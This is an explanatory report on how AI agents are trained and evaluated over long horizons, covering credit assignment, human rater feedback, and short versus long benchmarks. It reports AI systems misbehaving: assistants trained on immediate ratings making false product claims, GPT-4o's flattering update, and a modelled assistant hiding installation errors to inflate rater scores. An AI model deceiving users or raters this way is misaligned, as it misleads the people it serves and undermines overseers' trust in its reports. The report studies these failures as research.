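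### When more attempts do not help

The agent learns nothing from averaging if it never succeeds. Every attempt scores zero, so the group's average is also zero and no step receives credit or blame. Rare success is nearly as bad, because if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups of eight contain only failures. More attempts alone won't help if the agent cannot succeed by chance, but developers can start some attempts close to the goal or provide human demonstrations.

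Averaging can also make the wrong first step look better when the right one depends on skills the agent lacks. Suppose reading the log leads to success 90% of the time if the agent then traces the fault to its source, and never otherwise. If the agent currently traces the fault in 10% of attempts, it succeeds 9% of the time after reading the log, compared with 30% of the time when it guesses.

If the agent chooses each first step equally often, reading the log currently earns an average credit of about −0.1. More attempts will make that estimate more precise but won't change its sign, because the credit reflects an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action does than the agent's usual behaviour if the agent then carries on as it does now. It does not measure how well the action would work after further training.

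The agent may still learn the correct strategy. Whenever it reads the log, traces the fault and succeeds, training makes all of those steps more likely. Reading the log becomes the better choice once the agent traces the fault in more than a third of its attempts. Until then, training also makes the agent read the log less often, which gives it fewer chances to practise tracing faults. If it stops reading the log before it has learned to trace them, it won't learn the correct strategy.

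Agents trained on a single final score can also settle into repeating safe actions. Zhang describes this happening in an experiment called RAGEN, but treats it as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law about long tasks.

### Sharing out the credit

Several methods start from the final result and try to give each step its share of the credit. Developers can also write rewards for intermediate progress by hand or have another model judge each step.

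*Reward redistribution* trains a second model to predict the final result at every point in an attempt, then credits each step with the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success starts at 30%, rises to 50% when the agent reads the log, and falls to 5% when it deletes the wrong file. The attempt then fails. Reading the log gets +0.20, deleting the file gets −0.45, and the remaining steps together get −0.05. These add up to −0.30, the amount GRPO would give to every step.

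Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced this method in *RUDDER* (2018) and proved that moving rewards within an episode doesn't change the best strategy as long as the total reward stays the same. They tested it on a task much like the choice between A and B. The correct first two moves lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any others earned 50 immediately and nothing later.

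| Steps until the late reward | Episodes needed by an older method, Q(λ) | Episodes needed by RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14,720 | 996 |
| 20 | 186,874 | 1,049 |

The paper describes RUDDER as exponentially faster, but over this range the older method's learning time grew only slightly faster than the square of the delay. The comparison also leaves out full-return learning, which solves this task quickly. On another task, with a delay of 35 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,900 episodes, full-return learning about 50,000 and a bootstrapping method about 383,000.

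RUDDER's advantage was smaller on tasks its inventors had not designed to have late rewards. Across 52 Atari video games, its final average score was higher than the standard program's on 29 and lower on 23. The prediction model takes time to train, works less well on very long episodes and can credit actions that did not contribute to the reward. Liu and colleagues use a similar idea for language-model agents, but give inaccurate predictions less weight. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

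In *hindsight credit*, Harutyunyan and colleagues compare how likely the agent was to take an action with how likely it is to have taken that action given the outcome. In the first version of the software example, the agent reads the log in 50% of all attempts but in 83% of successful ones. Dividing 83% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.67, so each success gives reading the log a credit of 1.67 − 1, or +0.67. Guessing has a ratio of 0.33 and gets −0.67. Since 30% of attempts succeed, the average credits over all attempts are +0.2 and −0.2, the same as before.

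Using this ratio makes credit less noisy. Suppose the agent also writes a short note in half of its attempts, and the note makes no difference. Half of the successful attempts also include the note, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is always zero. Under GRPO, the note would get +0.7 or −0.3 each time, and its credit would be zero only on average. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the further the ratio is from 1, the greater the action's effect on the outcome.

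*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) estimates a similar ratio by having the language model calculate the probability of its own action twice, once with the original text and once with the final outcome added. The agent completed 96.35% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. This was 5.47 percentage points more than the published score for an earlier method, GiGPO. But the method can't learn from failure alone, because when an attempt scores zero, multiplying the score by any hindsight weight still gives zero.

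GiGPO makes a *step-level comparison* by finding moments when the agent faced the same situation in different attempts and comparing what happened after each choice. If two attempts both reach the kitchen with a dirty cup, and only the one that then goes to the sink succeeds, GiGPO credits the move to the sink, regardless of what either attempt did earlier. The comparison only works when situations recur, and it can mislead when two situations look the same but have different histories.

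*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much step-level comparison adds on ALFWorld, using a small language model.

| Source of credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step-level comparison only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
| Mixture that varies from step to step | 96.88% |

The varying mixture relied more on step-level comparison when the agent had written text to which it assigned a low probability. The two sources worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that finer credit does not always improve results. The top result comes from a single trained model at its best point in training, though the model still completed 96.09% of tasks at the end.

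The same paper quotes a score of 72.8% for GRPO from earlier work, 13 points below the score of its own version of whole-attempt credit. Differences in training can therefore matter more than the method of assigning credit, so the 5.47-point gap between RELACE's score and GiGPO's published score is hard to interpret.

Longer search tasks provide some further evidence. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) trained agents to cite the earlier turns that had supplied important evidence, then compared the cited turns in successful and failed attempts. On questions that required many searches, the agents beat the best competing methods by 8.5 and 5.6 points, depending on model size. The test had only 83 questions, so the larger gap is about seven answers. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, which would be false for a strategy whose early steps help only in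 combination with later ones.

### What a written record cannot settle

All these methods are meant to extract more information from completed attempts. But Zhang proves that a record of what an agent read, what it did and whether it succeeded is sometimes not enough to determine whether an action helped or harmed.

Suppose an agent manages a server that is equally likely to be in hidden condition X or Y. The agent restarts the server in X and waits in Y, using a signal that the record omits. Every attempt succeeds. The record therefore shows the same text each time, an even split between restarting and waiting, and only successes. Both worlds in the table fit this record.

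| | Restart in X | Wait in X | Restart in Y | Wait in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On record? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| World 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| World 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

In world 1, always restarting would succeed every time and always waiting would succeed half the time, so restarting has an effect of +1/2. In world 2 the figures are reversed, so the effect is −1/2. More records of the same kind, however many, would not show which world the agent was in, and neither would analyzing them with a more capable model.

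The example requires the agent's choice to depend on something missing from the record. Ordinary training largely avoids this because the agent chooses partly at random, based on the text in front of it. As in an experiment, this randomness would sometimes make the agent wait in X and restart in Y, and the failures would reveal the difference. The problem is more serious for records of people's work, or of agents whose inputs nobody fully saved.

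When the record is not enough, developers can restore the exact situation before the action, try each alternative and compare the results. Zhang shows that the average difference then measures the action's effect without bias, as long as everything after the action follows the same rules in both cases. Reloading only the text does not restore the situation, because the server might now be in the other condition. Restoring a full software environment can take seconds to minutes each time, and developers cannot undo an email the agent has already sent.

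## What do human raters reward when they cannot wait for the outcome?

Every method in the previous section needs a final result to score. Much of what people want from AI has no such result, or has one that arrives long after training ends. A developer can check within minutes whether repaired software runs, but may have to wait five years to find out whether someone is glad they took an AI's career advice. Developers therefore ask people to judge the AI's behaviour now, and use the raters' guesses about the future in place of the outcome.

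### From choices to a training signal

Raters usually compare two outputs, such as two replies to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot. The reward model gives each output a score, and the method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output 1 to output 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices that raters actually made are as likely as possible under this formula. When they then train the AI on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting far from the original model. The choices reveal only differences between scores, because adding 5 points to every score would predict exactly the same choices.

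The evaluation window depends on how much the rater sees before choosing and how many later scores the program counts when it learns. For a chatbot, both are usually limited to a single reply.

### Early lessons from live rewards

Before chatbots, researchers had people train programs by watching them and pressing keys. In Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 42 people trained a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, pressing one key to give it a point and another to take a point away. The robot's program learned to predict the trainer's points and chose moves to collect as many as possible. Different trainers got programs with different discount factors, from 0 (only the immediate reward counts) to 1 (later rewards count as much as immediate ones).

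The robots reached the goal less often as the discount factor increased. The difference between factors of 0 and 0.9 was probably not due to chance, though the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been. A second test used reward models that 19 earlier trainers had produced for a different task, driving a simulated car up a hill. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the car collected more predicted reward than it did with a factor of 0.

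Knox and Stone blame trainers' generosity. In earlier experiments that they checked, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose programs could barely play Tetris. If a robot earns an average of half a point per step by walking in circles, circling forever is worth 50 points with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 1.7 points with a factor of 0.7. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot will avoid the goal unless reaching it is worth more than circling. In the maze experiment, 35 of the 42 trainers' reward models contained at least one loop that gave more reward than punishment.

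The problem therefore comes partly from how the task ends. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, repeated the maze experiment with a program that treated reaching the goal as a return to the start, with more rewards to come. Finishing no longer cut off its rewards, and programs with a factor of 0.99 learned the maze well. They also seemed to learn where the goal was, not just the steps towards it, which would help if something blocked the usual path. The problem returned when the program updated its estimates mainly for situations close to its current one, as many practical programs do.

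Another reason to discount heavily is that a trainer's feedback may already account for the future. Knox and Stone designed their training method, TAMER, on the assumption that this feedback can be "a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behavior" (quoted in *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, 2019). If trainers press the reward key because they expect the behavior to turn out well, a program that also adds up later rewards counts the same future twice. TAMER therefore uses a discount factor of 0 and relies entirely on the trainer to judge long-term effects.

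### What a choice between clips means

Whether that reliance is safe depends on what people mean when they call one clip better than another. Most researchers who study training from comparisons have assumed that people prefer the clip in which the AI earned more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible play. They call the size of that departure *regret*.

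One example is a pair of clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The car has lost nothing by the end of the first clip, so that clip has the higher reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

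where V is the most that anyone could still earn from that situation. The first four weeks of strategies A and B from the worked example give very different results under the two accounts. The best possible total for the year is 148 points, from using B throughout. Someone who has spent four weeks on A can still switch to B and earn 132 in the remaining 48 weeks. Someone who has spent them on B has only six costly weeks left and can earn 156.

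| Clip | Reward in the clip | Most that can still be earned | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of A | 4 | 132 | 136 | 12 |
| Four weeks of B | −8 | 156 | 148 | 0 |

A rater who judges by the reward in the clip scores A 12 points higher than B, while a rater who judges by regret scores B 12 points higher than A. Under the formula, a 12-point gap makes each rater almost certain to choose the one they score higher.

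The regret account helps B only if the rater knows that B's losses will end. Suppose the rater mistakes B's clip for one of strategy C, which loses 2 points a week indefinitely. The rater then thinks that the best total for the year is 52, from using A throughout, and that after four weeks of C the remaining weeks can add at most 48. B's clip therefore has a regret of 52 − (−8 + 48), or 12, and A's clip has none. This rater rejects B as firmly as the first rater did, so a mistaken forecast can bias ratings against B as much as a short window can.

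Ratings of what happened within the clip can also be harmless. The table shows which strategy a program learns if it receives an accurate rating every week.

| What each rating measures | Program counts only the current rating | Program adds up the year's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned that week | A | B |
| Departure from the best play | B | B |

The program learns the wrong strategy only if neither the rater nor the program looks ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reports a test of this on a simulated grid. When the feedback consisted of ordinary step-by-step rewards, TAMER, which counts only the current rating, did badly, while two methods that look further ahead did well. TAMER also struggled with feedback that measured each action's advantage, which should have suited it better, although other experiments had found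 that it could handle such feedback.

Adding up ratings of the second kind is safe here because the year has a fixed length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about developers who make this substitution without realising it. The substitution can go wrong in tasks that end when the AI succeeds, because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores. If the true score for every step is -1 and the learned scores are all 2 points too high, the AI gains 1 point per step and can keep raising its total by never finishing.

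To find out which account describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Arriving earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The researchers discarded the answers of people who had not understood the rules, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret account assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for reward within the clip and 50% for guessing. Both accounts leave most of the variation unexplained. But among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position, so they were considering what would happen after the clip ended.

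These volunteers had played the game and could see the whole map. Knox and colleagues note that their account assumes raters can recognise good play, which is less true of raters with less expertise. They also suspect that training and the wording of the question can change what raters base their judgements on. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues that idea and points out that the main method for training language models on comparisons is consistent with either account. A chatbot developer therefore cannot tell from the method alone whether raters are looking ahead. Since a clip in chatbot training is typically a single reply, the AI will learn to serve the user's later interests only if raters look ahead.

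### Advice rated before and after its consequences

In the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built for RLHS, raters had good reason to consider how a purchase would turn out, but poor information for predicting it. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wanted to pay as little as possible. The shop offered three products. Only the assistant could see a list of their features, and that list was incomplete.

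The researchers scored the customer's real benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one earned the maximum score of 1.

A larger language model played the customer during training. It chatted with the assistants of two imaginary stores, chose what to buy and indicated which store's service it preferred. For the hindsight version, it received information on whether its purchase met the requirement before giving its preference. Each version of the assistant was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

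In one group of tests, training on immediate ratings raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. Training with hindsight feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its list did not give that television's resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight feedback correctly recommended one for $1,438.

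The study with 200 people found the same pattern. Those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings had an average benefit of −0.16, and 64% chose to return their purchase. Among those who used the assistant trained with hindsight, the average benefit was 0.43 and 23% chose to return their purchase. Immediate satisfaction correlated detectably with real benefit only for the assistant trained with hindsight.

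Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims, at least from small language models in a setting designed to allow such claims. It is weaker evidence about long delays, because participants typically finished in just under five minutes, learned the consequences almost immediately and never actually received a television.

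### How much hindsight is enough?

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings given with enough hindsight come as close as desired to ratings by someone who has seen everything. If a rater sees *w* steps of consequences, the part still unseen can change the difference between two results by at most

γʷ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the discount factor γ is below 1, and that the rater's choices follow the comparison formula, applied to what really happened.

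For strategies A and B, with weekly rewards between −2 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 114 points after one week. B's true lead is about 12 points, and the limit falls below that only after 46 weeks. B moves ahead in week 32. Before then, a rater who adds up the consequences so far will choose A, and B will look worse after ten weeks than after one. In the shop example, a little hindsight was enough because a single fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake.

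Developers can't usually wait 46 weeks, so the researchers recommend simulating the consequences. They argue that the simulation need not be very accurate as long as the assistant's words cannot influence it. Errors then add noise, but the assistant cannot earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. When they replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the assistant's own, weaker model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But a simulation that wrongly left out B's later gains would still mislead raters about B, even if the assistant could not influence it.

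Hindsight also shows only the consequences of the choice the customer made. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. A pension committee that stops tracking the managers it dismisses likewise can't tell whether keeping them would have been better.

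Hindsight ratings are also harder to interpret when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 points or lose 10. The gamble is the better decision, but it would be the worse one if the win were only 9 points. In both cases, a rater who always picks the better outcome will rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, so the rankings don't show whether the gamble was worth taking. Hindsight raters may also be prone to outcome bias, like the students who thought less of a surgeon's decision when the patient died.

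### Is good advice punished?

RLHS mainly shows bad advice earning high ratings. This is related to the claim that good but unwelcome advice earns low ones, because when a rater compares replies, choosing one means rejecting another. In another of the paper's examples, no television in the shop had 8K resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight said so, while the one trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. Training could have produced that false claim only if the simulated customer had, on the whole, chosen claims like it over honest answers.

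The results from real people give weaker support. Before they knew the consequences, they rated the more honest assistant only 0.05 points below the other. With about 100 people per assistant, chance could easily produce a gap that small. The raters neither noticeably punished honesty nor rewarded it, so training on such ratings would not encourage an assistant to remain honest if honesty meant losing something else, such as a sale.

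The honest advice in the shop experiment also required little of customers, who at worst had to pay more or go home without a television. To follow advice that resembles strategy B, people must accept a real loss first, as when a tutor refuses to give a student the answer or a doctor recommends painful exercises. People might well rate such advice lower at the time, but the experiment did not test this.

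### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update shows how short-term ratings can affect both how a model is trained and which model is released. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

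Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

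OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Once all users had the model and staff were watching for problems, the fault took only days to notice. A longer trial might have caught it, but so might a test for flattery on the first day.

The case is weaker evidence that the new ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without those ratings. It also found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Its statements include no measure of whether users who liked the flattering answers were worse off later. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and said it would in future block a release over concerns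 about the model's behaviour even when the figures looked good.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Better information can reduce these problems. People looked ahead in the delivery game once they understood it, and in the shop they lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant once they knew what they had bought. But raters may see a smaller share of what AI agents do as the agents take on longer tasks. An agent's records can run to thousands of lines, and much of its work happens out of sight.

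In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, even if another would be better.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −2, and hiding the failure makes it −3 because the user won't know to fix it. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it left the computer alone, which is worth 0. The rater values silence at −1 and so prefers it to a visible error at −2. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds. Lang and colleagues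 call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant makes the rater overestimate the result by more than the best strategy would.

Raters can also undervalue good work that they cannot see. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 points, but the assistant reports it so briefly that the rater thinks there is only a 60% chance it worked, and values it at 2.4. A long, cluttered report would convince the rater completely but waste the user's time, reducing the real value to 3. Training would favour the long report because the rater would score it 3 instead of 2.4. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means making the result worse for the user in order to make a better impression on the rater.

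Overjustification is more direct evidence than the shop experiment that ratings can punish a correct strategy. The brief report is the better choice, and it is rated lower only because the rater cannot see how well the installation went. For the same reason, training might favour a version of strategy B that spent some of its resources on looking productive during the ten costly weeks.

Lang and colleagues prove that if ratings of this kind lead to a strategy that is not truly the best, that strategy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that raters' choices follow the usual formula, and that raters always see the same thing when the same event occurs. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the AI behaves in every situation and reasoned perfectly about it, but the researchers consider this unrealistic.

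A more practical remedy is to account for raters' beliefs when training the reward model. For example, a developer who knew that raters took silence as a good sign could correct for it. In small experiments, this sometimes improved the result. But the developer has to know what raters believe, and even then, two different sets of values can lead raters to make the same choices. In that case, the developer cannot tell which set is right from more comparisons of the same kind, and has to let raters see more of what the AI did.

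## Do short tests pick the agents that do best over long runs?

Developers choose between AI agents during training, when they stop the weaker runs early, and again afterwards, when they decide which finished agents to release or use. Both choices usually rest on tests much shorter than the work the agent will eventually do. Short tests cost less to run, and they pick the right agent whenever the one that does best early also does best later. Researchers can check how often this happens by letting every agent finish and comparing the early ranking with the final one.

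### Stopping weak training runs early

Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much each update changes the model. Nobody can reliably predict the best settings, so developers start many runs at once with different settings. *Successive halving* saves computing by checking the runs at intervals and dropping the worst. In one common arrangement, 81 runs train for 1 unit of time each. The best 27 continue to 3 units, the best 9 to 9 units, the best 3 to 27 units and the best one to 81. This takes 297 units, while training all 81 runs to the end would take 6,561.

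Suppose each unit is a week and each run follows either strategy A or strategy B from the worked example at the start of the report. If at least 27 runs follow A, the first check removes every B. Moving the first check to week 27, when B leads by 48 points to 27, would save B. But the runs would use 2,187 units before the first elimination, more than seven times as many as the whole original contest.

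*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) divides the computing between several groups of runs. Some groups start with many runs and drop most of them early, while one trains a handful to the end and drops none. On some problems this compromise was more than ten times faster than competing methods, so early scores must often be a good guide to final ones.

*Population-based training*, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the runs it drops. In a typical version, a run in the bottom fifth copies the model and settings of a run in the top fifth, changes the settings slightly and continues training. This lets settings change during training, which helps because a learning rate that is right early on is often too high later.

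Whether any B runs survive can depend on how often reviews happen. Suppose five of ten runs follow A and five follow B, and each review ranks them by points earned since the previous review. If reviews happen every four weeks, those in weeks 4 and 8 each remove two B runs. The last B run will probably survive a tie in week 12 and have the top score in week 16, when other runs start copying it. The copies skip B's early losses because they start with its current model. If reviews happen every two weeks, they remove the last B run by week 6.

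### Why a low learning rate looks better at first

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found a clear case in which early results mislead. They studied methods that automatically tune the learning rate to minimize error a certain number of steps ahead. Even when that number was 100, the methods set learning rates at least 100 times too low.

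Each training update uses a small random sample of data, so a high learning rate makes the model's parameters jitter around their best values. Lowering the rate removes most of the jitter within a short time, which improves the score. It also slows the rest of the model's learning, but that hurts the score only later.

A simplified version of the mathematical example that Wu and colleagues analysed shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's error is the sum of 0.17 from jitter and 0.50 from what it hasn't learned yet. With the high learning rate, the unlearned part shrinks by 1% a step and the jitter stays the same. Cutting the rate to a fifth of that removes most of the jitter within ten steps, but the unlearned part shrinks by only 0.2% a step.

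| Learning rate | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it high | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Cut it at once | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The best plan is to keep the learning rate high and cut it near the end. Cutting it for the last 20 of the 300 steps leaves an error of 0.06. But anyone who judges by the error after ten steps will cut the rate immediately, and population-based training can make the same choice at every evaluation.

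Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) acknowledged this problem in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. They assumed that if two models have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better, and they selected part of the population on that basis. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, their method beat the original Population Based Training and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule.

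The problem also affects reinforcement learning. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) report in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that the original population-based training can eventually fall behind random search, which tries settings at random and copies nothing. To fix this, they train several groups in parallel, review some often and others rarely, and let the groups exchange models. None of this shows that most slow starters would catch up if left alone. The bias is best established for settings like the learning rate, where researchers understand both the early benefit and the later harm.

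### A month or a year in the same shop

Long tests of finished agents are expensive. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothes shop, setting prices, ordering stock, shipping orders and handling returns. For the models with recorded prices, each attempt at a task lasting 30 to 45 simulated days cost about $1 to $31 in fees. A full simulated year cost $185 on average, and $670 for the most expensive model.

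Scores run from 0 to 1. Growth in the shop's net assets counts for 70%, on-time shipping and returns for 20%, and attendance for 10%. The short-task scores are averages over 11 tasks.

| Model | 30 to 45 days | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
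| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads both columns, so a developer who picked the best model on the short tasks would also have picked the best one over the year. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.75, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. With seven models, unrelated orders would give a correlation at least that high about 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the short tasks were informative. The order of the top four over the year means little, though, because their scores are within 0.01 of one another and close to the maximum, and the growth part of the score is capped.

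The short tasks were a poor guide to whether to use an AI model at all. A simple scripted program averaged 0.764 on them and beat every model, so a shop owner who decided after a month would have kept the script. Over the year, the program scored about the same as it had on the short tasks, but every model except Gemini beat it.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues do not attribute the higher scores to the longer horizon, though, because the two set-ups differed in several other ways that may explain them. Most short tasks included shocks such as a failing supplier or a sudden fall in demand, while the year-long runs had none. The year-long runs also used a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Unlike the harness for the short tasks, it summarised earlier events when the model's working memory filled up.

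Running the agents for a year also revealed failures that a one-month test could easily miss, even if it accurately measured their skill at pricing and ordering. In four of nine attempts, Gemini sat waiting on the mistaken assumption that a background process was running the shop. Those attempts scored about 0.1, while the other five averaged 0.799. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the job finished on day 185 and stopped.

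### Did short training teach a model not to invest?

In the same study, training a smaller model on short tasks improved its results on tasks at least twice as long. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, was trained on five tasks lasting 7 to 15 days and tested on the 11 tasks lasting 30 to 45 days. Training used GRPO, which gives every step of an attempt the same credit. The average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of attempts that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. The model also shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%, and handled more returns.

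But the trained model placed fewer purchase orders than before, even though it ran the shop for longer before reaching its turn limit. Buying stock is the shop's main investment, because the shop pays up front and gets the money back only as customers buy.

Short tasks could plausibly teach a model to avoid investing in stock. When a task ends, unsold stock counts only at its salvage value. Suppose new stock takes 5 days to arrive and another 15 to sell. In a 15-day task, no order can sell out before the end, but in a 45-day task, any order placed in the first 25 days can. A model trained only on short tasks might learn to order little, which is right for those tasks, and then wrongly do the same in longer ones.

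Other explanations fit equally well. Before training, the model almost never made a profit, so many of its orders may have been bad ones that it was right to stop placing. It already restocked too little, and each order used up a turn that it could have spent on shipping. Two of the training tasks were called "cash-crunch" and "final-clearance", and may have rewarded selling off stock however long they ran. Larger models that had no training in this shop also ordered too little. Stock ran out because of late or inadequate ordering in 26% of the main test's attempts, and in 60 of the 693 attempts the model never ordered anything.

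A fair test would be to train a second copy of the model on 30- to 45-day versions of the same tasks and compare how much the two copies order. Until someone does this, the fall in orders is a reason to suspect the short tasks but does not show that they caused it.

Discounting can cause the same mistake even in long tasks, just as it can make a program reject strategy B. Raghuvanshi and colleagues warn that a program that discounts later sales and counts only cash would sell its stock and not replace it. Their scoring reduces the problem by counting the salvage value of stock as soon as it arrives.

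### Five hundred days as a chief executive

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), AI models run a simulated software company for 500 days. They start with $1 million and no customers, and try to finish with as much cash as possible. They make decisions about prices, advertising and product development, and go bankrupt if cash falls below zero. Each of the 16 models ran the company three times. The table shows some of the results, with the final cash from each model's best run.

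| Model | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.04 million | None |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nothing | 3 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | Run once |

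After three or four weeks, the best strategies would have looked bad to a manager who checked only cash. Claude Fable 5's best run had lost 37% of its money by day 30, leaving about $626,000, because it was spending on customers, product quality and capacity. The rule-based program, which beat every model, spent more than $6,000 a day on development but did not advertise until day 20, so it had spent about $120,000 before it could win any customers.

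A later review could have produced the opposite error. GPT-5.5 built up $6.58 million partway through its best run, far more than Claude Opus 4.8 had at the end of its own best run, but finished with $33,000. Early survival was also a poor guide. The reported survival times imply that four of the 25 bankruptcies came after day 365, so a test lasting a full simulated year would have counted those four runs as survivors. One of them was a Claude Fable 5 run that failed on day 385.

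Choosing the models that never went bankrupt would not have worked either. Only Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 avoided bankruptcy in every run, and even their best runs ended with less than 40% of the starting cash. The rule would also have excluded the only three models that made money, because each of them went bankrupt at least once.

Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, in which the models were told to maximise cash over the shorter period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. The researchers conclude that today's models struggle even with short-term goals. They may be right, but making a profit in 50 days may also be very hard, since customers pay monthly and winning them costs money first. The result is little help in choosing a model for 500 days. The 50-day test also differs from stopping a 500-day run on day 50, because a model told it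 has only 50 days should invest less.

One early measure, forecast accuracy, looked informative. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models did. But the models compared were already known to be good or bad, so the result doesn't show that forecast accuracy could distinguish models closer in ability.

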